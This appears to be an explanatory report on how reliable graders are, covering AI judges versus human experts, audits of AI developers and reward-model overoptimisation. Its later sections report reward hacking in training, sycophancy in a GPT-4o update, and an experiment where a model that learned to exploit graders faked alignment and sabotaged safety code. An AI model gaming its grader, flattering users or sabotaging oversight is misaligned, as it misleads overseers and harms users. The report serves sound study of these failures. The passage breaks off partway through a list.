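Disagreement on this scale means a single committee's verdict is weak evidence about a paper, but it doesn't show that reviewers are biased. Bias pushes grades in a consistent direction, for example against an unfashionable topic. Two committees drawn at random from the same pool would tend to share that bias, which could even make them agree more often. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references.

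Averaging more grades reduces random variation, but not a shared bias. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was, about half the variation in scores came from views of the paper that reviewers shared and half from personal opinion. If so, shared views account for about n / (n + 1) of the variation in average scores from n reviewers, which is 50% for one reviewer, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

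Real committees seem to have done worse than the model predicts. Each committee had at least three reviewers per paper, so the two committees' average scores should have correlated at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.55 as consistent with their estimate, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for single reviewers.

They also checked whether the scores predicted how often other researchers cited a paper over the next seven years. Among accepted papers, the scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers have similar scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. Even so, a principal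 might reasonably use such reviewers to screen out weak work without relying on them to rank the best.

### Independent audits of AI developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits of companies that build the most powerful AI models. The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. Similar laws in California and New York don't require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety requirements, which include following a safety framework that the developer writes.

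| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Can pay depend on a favourable result? | Yes, in practice | No | No, the law forbids it |
| Does anyone back-check the audit? | Very rarely | Yes, 20% of readings | The law doesn't require it |

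The Illinois law also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and requires auditors to disclose their methods and any conflicts of interest. These rules should make it harder for a developer to pay for a particular verdict. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one for the next audit, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. An auditor with a valuable reputation may have more to lose from a false report, though Duflo and colleagues point out that reputation has not reliably kept American auditing honest without oversight.

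The Illinois law provides some outside checks. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. Employees who work on serious safety risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. Developers that violate the law, including by failing to have an audit, face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties don't apply to auditors who wrongly approve a developer.

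Illinois could move closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. The law already charges large developers for its administration, and legislators could use a similar fund to pay auditors whom the state assigns. Assigning a new auditor every year might be wasteful, because it takes time to learn how a complex company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

Back-checks would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same pollutant again. Two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, much as the NeurIPS committees disagreed about papers. The state could start with questions that have definite answers, such as whether a developer published the required risk summaries by the time it released a model. On matters of judgment, one disagreement would be weak evidence against an auditor.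 There would be much stronger evidence of leniency if randomly chosen back-checks repeatedly found more problems than the original audits did.

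## Tests of AI judges against human experts

Better incentives made Gujarat's audits more accurate, but AI judges aren't paid, so their wrong grades are more likely to come from lacking the ability to do the work or giving weight to the wrong things. Researchers test for this by having AI judges and human experts grade the same work. The results vary widely with the kind of work.

### Marking 761 university assignments

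In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three AI models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best prompt for each model, and tested the models on the remaining 608.

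British universities mark out of 100 and sort the marks into degree classes, with 70 and above counting as a First. The three models gave middling marks to almost every assignment, and a weighted average of their marks fell in the right class for 63% of assignments at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

| Human mark | Average error of the AI marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
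| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

When human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the AI marks differed by only about 3. A second human marker would also narrow the gap somewhat, because an essay with a high mark, such as 75, probably had a slightly generous first marker. In an older study of British psychology degrees, first and second markers' marks on compulsory units correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. If both markers spread their marks equally, a 10-mark difference from the first becomes, on average, a difference of 4.7 to 9.3 from the second. The AI figure is below that range, so inconsistent human marking probably explains only part of the narrowing.

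Telling the models to stop bunching their marks didn't make any of them more accurate. Corsi and colleagues also rescaled the marks to match the human spread, but this increased the average error because it enlarged the mistakes too. A marker who can't tell an excellent essay from an average one keeps its average error down by staying near the middle, so the bunching may result from poor judgment rather than a separate bias.

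When each model marked 165 assignments five times, the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of them, depending on the model. The models often erred in the same direction. All three marked too high or all three marked too low on 63% of assignments, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where their marks differed most from those of the human markers.

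The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, which announced the project's first results in May, suggested that accuracy differed between universities because their ranges of grades differed. The later paper found that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Nobody has identified what explains the rest, which is a good reason to follow the advice in ai@cam's *AI in university assessment* and test a model on your own students' work before using it. Even the direction of the average error can differ between studies. All three models marked lower than people on average, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that a different study found the opposite.

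### Where AI judges come close to experts

AI judges did much better on school exams. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers to practice papers for GCSEs, the exams most English pupils take at 16. Two examiners had marked each answer independently. The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. In English, agreement was 0.75 between GPT-5.5 and the examiners and 0.65 between the two examiners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

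This is possible because an examiner's mark combines a standard that examiners share with the examiner's own quirks. Comparing two examiners involves two sets of quirks, while comparing one examiner with a steady AI judge involves only one. If the agreement scores behave like correlations and the quirks are independent, a marker who applied the shared standard perfectly would score about 0.81 against each examiner, the square root of the 0.65 that two examiners score against each other. An AI judge can therefore score above 0.65, although researchers often call the score between two experts a ceiling. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5's marks correlate with the shared standard at about 0.93 (0.75 / 0.81), compared with 0.81 for a single examiner's marks.

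Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, which wrote the practice papers, and the English result is based on only eight questions. GCSE mark schemes also list in detail what earns a mark, and the sample covered the full range of ability, which makes it easier for markers to agree on who did better.

Other recent comparisons cover professional work:

- *GDPval* (2025), a test from OpenAI, asks experts to compare pieces of work from their own occupations, which takes over an hour per comparison. OpenAI also trained a model to make the same comparisons.
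- HealthBench, also from OpenAI, uses a model to check medical answers against doctors' criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, tested English-language graders on 52 of the original cases.
- *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares AI and expert scores on business case studies.
- *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks, using pass/fail criteria.

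| Work | Measure | AI and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE English | Agreement beyond chance | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GCSE maths | Agreement beyond chance | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GCSE sciences | Agreement beyond chance | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| GDPval | Same preference | 66% | 71% |
| HealthBench | Balanced accuracy score (F1) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Business cases | Scores within ten points | 40% | 47% |
| MKA | Same pass/fail verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |

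The size of the gap between a grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with one another can be misleading. *MKA* reports that its grader reached 96.4% of the agreement between experts, but the grader disagreed with the experts on 3.8% of verdicts, 19 times as often as the experts disagreed with one another (0.2%). The gap in GDPval is larger, at five points, but the experts there disagreed with one another 29% of the time, so the grader wasn't much worse than another expert.

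After giving their own scores, the experts in the business study also judged whether the AI's grading was acceptable. They found 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable, although only 40% of the AI's scores were within ten points of theirs. Experts will evidently accept grades they would not have given, so their approval is weaker evidence than a match with grades they gave independently.

### Faults that AI judges miss

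An AI judge can agree well with experts on average and still fail on one criterion. Suppose a judge grades medical answers on ten criteria and agrees closely with doctors on nine, but gives nearly every answer full marks for avoiding demographic bias, including answers the doctors consider biased. Its average agreement would look good, but it couldn't help anyone find the biased answers.

A principal without medical knowledge can spot such a failure by checking how much the judge's marks vary on each criterion. If they hardly vary, he should ask an expert to read a sample before he trusts them.

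Agreement with experts also doesn't show which faults a judge can detect. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this using records of work by research agents, which are AI systems that search for information and write reports on it. They had a language model add a single fault to each record and two people confirm that the fault was there. A judge then scored the original and altered versions separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

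| Judge | Faults in reasoning | Faults in using tools | Faults in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

The highest figure in each column is the best score among all 14 judges. A few scores for particular kinds of fault were much higher. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 91% on structural faults in tool use, but the percentages imply that there were only eleven such faults.

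Equal scores for the two versions counted as a failure, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than a coin toss. One smaller model, Qwen3-32B, got 0% on reasoning, which could hardly happen unless it gave both versions the same score in nearly every pair. The judges probably failed more often by missing the fault than by preferring the faulty version, but that is still a problem for a principal who relies on them to catch such faults.

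Judges did better when they scored the work piece by piece. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. But some faults, such as a report drifting away from the question, were easier to see in the whole document, so it is worth having the judge score the work both ways if the budget allows.

### Tests a principal can run without judging the work

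A principal can test a judge himself by changing the work in ways that should affect the grade predictably. The grade should stay the same if he repeats the grading or changes the length, wording or layout, and it should fall if he plants a fault. He can also swap the order of two answers, because a judge that picks whichever comes first will then pick a different answer.

The Judge Reliability Harness from Dev and colleagues automates all of these except the swap. The team took ten items from each of three collections. One contains school essays marked from 1 to 6. The other two, HarmBench and FORTRESS, contain chatbot replies that a judge checks for harmful content or help with security threats. GPT-4o mini rewrote each item, Gemini 3 Pro checked that the rewrites were as intended, and a person reviewed the results. Four AI judges then graded the new versions. The table shows how often,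 on average, they gave the expected grade.

| Change | School essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Different layout | 43% | 56% | 78% |
| Different wording | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter | 48% | – | 73% |
| Rewritten so that the verdict should flip | – | 63% | 50% |

The 38% for identical essays is how often the harness found that the judge gave the expected grade. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean erratic marking, because a judge can miss the expected grade in the same way every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks for these essays had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected marks but were off by 0.9 of a mark on average, so it seems to have ranked the essays well while using a different scale. A principal who doesn't know the expected grades should compare the judge's own grades before and after each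 change.

The last row matters most because a judge that approves everything will pass every stability test, and only a planted fault will expose it. On FORTRESS, the judges detected the change of verdict only half the time.

Good planted faults are hard to make, however. In a fourth collection, the team altered 16 records of AI agents' work by machine so that each broke a rule, and a person had to correct 14 of the alterations. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations, while the other three judges missed two each. A principal who can't write subtle faults could pay an expert to write a set once and reuse it, as long as the judge's developer never sees it. He can also plant cruder faults himself, such as attaching an answer to the wrong question or changing a figure so that it contradicts its cited source.

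The three models in the university study gave nearly the same marks each time they graded the same work, but their marks for the best work were about 12 points too low. A principal can reject a judge for being inconsistent, but he needs checked cases or planted faults before accepting a consistent one.

### Length and self-preference

*Length bias* means giving longer answers better grades than they deserve. It is hard to detect from grades alone, because longer work is often better. The University of Cambridge's announcement lists length among the features that AI models reward too much, but in the paper, a combined measure of length and information density was associated with higher marks from both people and models. The clearest difference was in sentence complexity, which was associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable connection with human marks. Lengthening an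 answer without adding substance is a better test for length bias, because any rise in the grade must then come from length.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. The judge may be right to favour them, because they may be better, just as longer answers may be. Showing bias requires comparing the judge with experts. If experts prefer a model's answers to a rival's 50% of the time and the model, acting as judge, prefers them 60% of the time, the extra ten points suggest self-preference.

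The GDPval grader could favour work from OpenAI's models. Documentation from UK Government BEIS describes a run in which the grader, which uses GPT-5, graded GPT-5's own work. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of anonymous online notes, says the grader agrees less with experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models, and calls this self-bias. The notes also say agreement is highest on work from weak models, which is easier to tell apart from human work. The lower agreement therefore doesn't prove favouritism, because work from strong models may just be harder to grade.

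Someone without access to experts can bring in a second grader from another company. When a grader and a model it grades come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second grader. If the rank falls, one of the graders is biased or mistaken, but the comparison doesn't show which.

### When experts are a poor yardstick

Some defenders of AI judges object that experts make mistakes too. A better judge can therefore agree with experts less often than a worse one. For example, if experts give the right verdict on 80% of items, a perfect judge would agree with them only 80% of the time, while a judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the experts would agree 100% of the time.

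Comparing an AI judge with a human expert is least informative where experts often disagree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L*, two doctors applied identically worded criteria to the same medical answers and reached the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. If a judge agrees with one doctor on 70% of such items, it is hard to tell how many of the disagreements are the judge's errors.

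One remedy is to settle the disagreements first and then compare the judge with the settled verdicts. The two doctors scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the settled verdicts, compared with 0.76 against each other. The higher scores are probably inflated, because the settled verdicts started from the doctors' own. Settling disagreements also can't correct a mistake that both doctors made.

Planted faults avoid much of this problem, because the researchers know what they changed. The experts' taste can't explain the judges' low scores in *Time to REFLECT*, or why a judge reverses its verdict when two answers swap places. The objection is still a good reason to ignore a gap of a few points between AI judges and experts.

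### Flagging individual verdicts

A judge's overall error rate doesn't tell a principal which of its verdicts are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a method called SCUR that gives each verdict from a panel of AI judges a risk score, without using any right answers. It first learns how each judge usually behaves, including how strongly it follows the rest of the panel. For each new item, it then looks for three warning signs:

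- The panel as a whole doesn't clearly favour either answer.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their verdicts differ from what the other judges' verdicts would predict.
- Judges change their minds when the answers swap places or the instructions change.

SCUR compares each sign with its values on other items and converts it to a percentile, z, between 0 and 1. It combines the three as follows:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

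One item had percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which gave it a risk of 0.79. None of the percentiles was extreme, but together they put the item among those worth sending to a person. The panel's verdict on it was in fact wrong.

Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on five collections of questions. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority vote differed from the human preference on 34% of all items, but on only 20% of the half that SCUR rated least risky. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the panel's error rate fell from 23% overall to 6% in the less risky half. Much simpler methods, such as measuring how evenly the panel was split, achieved most of this reduction. The best of them lowered the error rate to 22% on Chatbot Arena and 8% on MMLU.

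SCUR's main advantage is on items where the judges agree. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, the whole panel chose the answer that the human voter had rejected. Counting votes would have made this verdict look as safe as possible, but SCUR gave it a risk of 0.97 because the judges' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. SCUR would probably have missed a shared mistake that didn't depend on the order or the instructions. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. A principal who can't judge the work still needs an expert to review the items that SCUR flags, but can focus the expert's time where mistakes are most likely.

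## Experiments on models trained against a grader

Agreement with experts shows how good a grader is on work not selected for its score. But developers also use graders to pick the best of many answers, or to train a model to produce better ones. Selecting or training for high scores favors good answers, but also answers that the grader overrates.

Suppose a grader correctly scores 99% of a model's answers, but the other 1% are bad answers that it scores above all the rest. An answer picked at random has a 1% chance of being bad. If you generate 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance is 63%, and with 500 answers it is over 99%, even though the grader is equally accurate in all three cases.

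### How true quality changes as the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used these choices to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

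They tried both picking the best of n answers and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself. To measure how far each method had moved the answers away from the original model's, they used the *KL divergence*. This is zero if two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

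Best of n: true quality = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β ln d)

The original model's average quality counts as zero. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the grader's errors pull it back down. Here is the first curve with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4:

| Answers to choose from | d | True quality of the chosen answer |
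|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

True quality peaks at d = α/2β, or 1.25, which takes about 12 answers. With about 1,400 answers, the chosen one is no better than a random pick. Its score from the small reward model keeps rising because the highest of 1,400 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 12. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

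In the second curve, quality rises for longer and falls more gently. With the same constants, it would peak at a d of about 4.5 and return to zero at about 12, but in practice the two methods have different constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

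Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the answers become unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more training data made the problem milder. Simple random errors wouldn't make quality fall. If each score were true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves of the same width, quality would rise by half as much as the score on average.

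A simulated gold grader can't show what happens when people's choices are a poor guide to quality. If labellers prefer confident answers, a gold model trained on their choices will too, and a small reward model that copies this preference will look accurate. The gold model and the small ones also shared an architecture, so they may share errors that human labels would have exposed. The language models were also too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. The experiment is good evidence that quality can peak and then fall while the score keeps rising, but developers can't use it to predict where the peak will be in another project.

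### Newer training runs

True quality doesn't always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models against small reward models and measured true quality with two larger reward models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the increase in the training score had no matching increase in true quality, but true quality had levelled off rather than collapsed. They attribute the levelling off to the penalty for drifting from the original model.

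The flat average hid large changes in behaviour. Neither reward model could check facts, but they gave high scores to different kinds of answer. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, the two language models invented details 83% and 95% of the time before training. These rates rose to 97% and 100% after training against one reward model and fell to 17% and 30% after training against the other. But training against the second reward model also raised the share of ordinary factual questions they left unanswered, from 10% and 21% to 67% and 98%.

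A third fault, adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests, did not become more common. Both reward models failed to detect it, but neither consistently gave higher scores to answers that contained it. Training seems to make errors more common when they raise the score, but not when the grader merely fails to detect them.

Learning to exploit a grader can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment with coding tasks from its own production training. Researchers gave a model information about ways to get a passing grade without doing the work, and it learned to use them in training. In unrelated settings, it then cooperated with malicious users, sometimes faked agreement with its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts fixed its behaviour in conversation,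 but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable prevented most of the wider effects, although it still learned to do so. The researchers supplied the information and chose tasks they knew to be exploitable, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Whether benchmarks predict the results of training

Developers can compare reward models on a benchmark that tests how often each one prefers the best of several fixed answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. They then checked whether its scores predicted how useful a reward model would be.

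Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the reward models chose when picking the best of 16. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the benchmark mainly identified the bad ones. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, provided they suited the model being trained. Some of the highest scorers gave poor results because they had been built from a different starting model or had learned from different kinds of prompt. It isn't surprising that the benchmark predicts reinforcement learning results less well, since picking the best of 16 is a mild search among the original model's answers, while training can move much further from them.

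*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained the same language model separately against two graders with similar scores on RewardBench 2, 87.9% and 88.5%. Both graders were language models that explain their choice before making it. The training score rose steadily in both runs, but the model's results on other tests improved in one run and collapsed in the other.

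When the two graders chose correctly, the one that led to the collapse gave a reason that didn't match the reference explanation 37% of the time, compared with 20% for the other. A grader that picks the kinder answer because it has bullet points will stop being reliable once a model learns to add bullet points to everything. This is only one pair of graders, and a single AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the graders' reasons matched them. Still, checking a grader's reasons takes far less computing than a training run.

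Benchmarks also count every error equally, although some do more damage than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified kind of model that a wrong score for an answer hardly matters if the model almost never gives that answer. Some errors even help, because a model can settle on a mediocre answer that it already gives often, and a grader that scores this answer too low may push the model towards a better one. Measures that allowed for these differences usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but their link to those results could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores are more closely linked to results than other benchmarks' scores are, both when reward models pick answers and when they are used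 for training.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to build the reward model from the same line of models as the one they are training. Wang, Du and colleagues found that this mattered little once reward models were equally accurate and trained on the same answers. A reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers from its own family, but models from that family were no better at exploiting it. More training data helped much more. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, the share of the score gain that wasn't real fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000. Mismatched reward models may therefore do badly because the answers are unlike those they were trained on, rather than because of their family.

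### Training against written rubrics

For tasks such as medical advice, many developers now replace the single score with a written rubric. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, an AI judge marks each one as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. The rubric makes the standard visible, but it can be incomplete, and the judge can misapply it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models, which took no part in training, graded answers with the same rubrics. On a sample of answers from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

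Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, last check | Strong judge, range over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, a growing share of the model's apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes. The strong judge made fewer mistakes, and they didn't become more common during training.

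Even with the strong judge, the rubric was a problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it judged without a rubric. On seven-point scales, it rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The panel may have marked down the longer answers for their length alone, but it also found them less accurate.

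Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors and other faults. They haven't tested this by changing the rubrics, and they ran each set-up only once. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong, so other rubrics may have the same gap. A principal can check for it by asking some judges to compare answers without the rubric.

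### A warning sign from an independent grader

A developer can have a second grader score the model regularly during training without ever using its scores as a reward. Let q be the true quality of the answers, and let b and c be the amounts by which the two graders overrate them:

training grader's score = q + b

independent grader's score = q + c

If b and c stay the same, both scores change by as much as q does. So if the training grader's score rises while the independent grader's falls, b − c must have grown. Either the training grader now overrates the answers more, or the independent grader scores the new kind of answer more harshly. The first explanation is more likely, because training pushes b upwards but has no direct effect on c.

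A widening gap between the two graders' scores is weaker evidence than a fall in the independent score, because the gap can widen even as the answers improve if the training grader uses a wider range of marks. A stall in the independent score is also weaker evidence, since the independent grader may be unable to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a stronger judge from another company score the model every 20 steps. On medical questions, the model's score from this independent judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Anyone who saw only the training judge's scores would have let both runs continue.

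Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the sign by giving a judge a known bias, a bonus for an irrelevant feature, and tracking the judge's score with and without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to earn the bonus. In the worst medical run, the model's score on a separate health test fell from 43% before training to 36%, while training without the bonus raised it to 47%. The two judge scores began to diverge anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a short trial run could miss the divergence.

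The sign also misses errors that both graders share, because b and c then rise together. In the medical runs with the strong judge, the panel's rubric scores rose along with the judge's, and only judging without the rubric exposed the decline. An average can also hide a serious fault. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on scores from a visual reward model, describes a robot that succeeded at its task more often even as one type of failure became more common. A principal who worries about a particular failure should count it separately.

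### How well the remedies work

The simplest way to use an independent grader is to stop training when its score peaks. In the science run, that would have prevented a drop of about 21 points. Part of that figure may be luck, because the highest of 30 scores will probably overstate the model's quality a little. It is safer to use one independent grader to choose when to stop and another to report the final quality.

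Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to give the same answers without it. This difference shrank as the model learned what the rubric asked for. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. However, the signal can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

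A penalty for moving away from the original model also limits optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early and gave no better quality at the same distance from the original. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Another remedy is to combine several reward models. As with panels of judges, averaging the models' scores does not remove the errors the models share, and training can still exploit those errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses which errors survive averaging.

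*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested more cautious ways to combine scores, such as using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree, and found that they helped. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors. Reward models worked better together if they had differed since their earliest training than if they differed only in the last stage of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the average score of four evaluators improved at first, but with more training its accuracy on school mathematics fell while the average score kept rising.

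Yang and colleagues tried ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the rubric criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't count on any one of them. On science questions, the average independent score late in training was 57% when half the criteria were ignored, compared with 50% when all were used. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all were used, so this method slows the decline but doesn't remove the need to stop training in time.

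Developers can also collect new preferences on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. If the constants in the formula for reinforcement learning stay the same and the distances from each round add together, splitting the training into k rounds raises final quality by βd ln k. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, two rounds add about 1.2 and four add about 2.5. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this repeated retraining directly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. New preferences also can't correct mistakes that the labellers keep making.

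Wang, Du and colleagues compared several remedies in the same set-up, including audits much like the back-checks in Gujarat. When they audited an answer, they replaced the small reward model's score with the average score from the two larger ones, and added a penalty if the small model had overrated the answer by a lot. They made the penalty larger when audits were rarer, to keep the average penalty across all answers the same. Two AI judges that were not used in training then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

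| Remedy | Comparisons the trained model won |
|---|---|
| Penalty for long answers | 60% |
| Lower score of two reward models | 61% |
| None | 67% |
| Audits of a random 2%, largest fines | 67% |
| Audits of a random 5% | 71% |
| Audits of a random 20%, smallest fines | 71% |
| Audits where two reward models disagreed most | 73% |

Two common remedies did worse than doing nothing, and frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. According to the larger reward models, the 2% audits halved the share of the score's gain that wasn't real, but the outside judges found almost no improvement. A grader is no longer independent once its scores enter training, even through a few audits.

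The last row's lead may be due to chance, and its audits covered 8% of answers instead of the planned 5%. Those audits also followed a fixed rule: any answer was audited if the two reward models' scores for it differed by more than a set amount. During training, slightly more answers than expected fell just below that threshold, much as the auditors in Gujarat had invented readings just below the legal limit. The excess was only 3.7% and could be chance, but random audits have no threshold for a model to stay under.

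## Company post-mortems of reward signals that misfired

Researchers who study flawed graders usually keep a better grader out of training, so they can see when the training score stops tracking quality. A company preparing a product may not have a better grader, and may learn of a fault only when someone notices odd behaviour. OpenAI and Google have published accounts of three faulty reward signals, which were discovered in different ways.

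### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for this tendency to please people at the expense of helping them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several weighted reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update discussed in the post added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding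 sycophancy in check.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how that can happen, suppose frank answers score 1 point more than flattering ones, and two changes each cut that lead by 0.6. Either change alone leaves frank answers 0.4 ahead. With both, flattering answers lead by 0.2, and training starts to push the model towards them. (OpenAI's account gives no weights, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

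Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.
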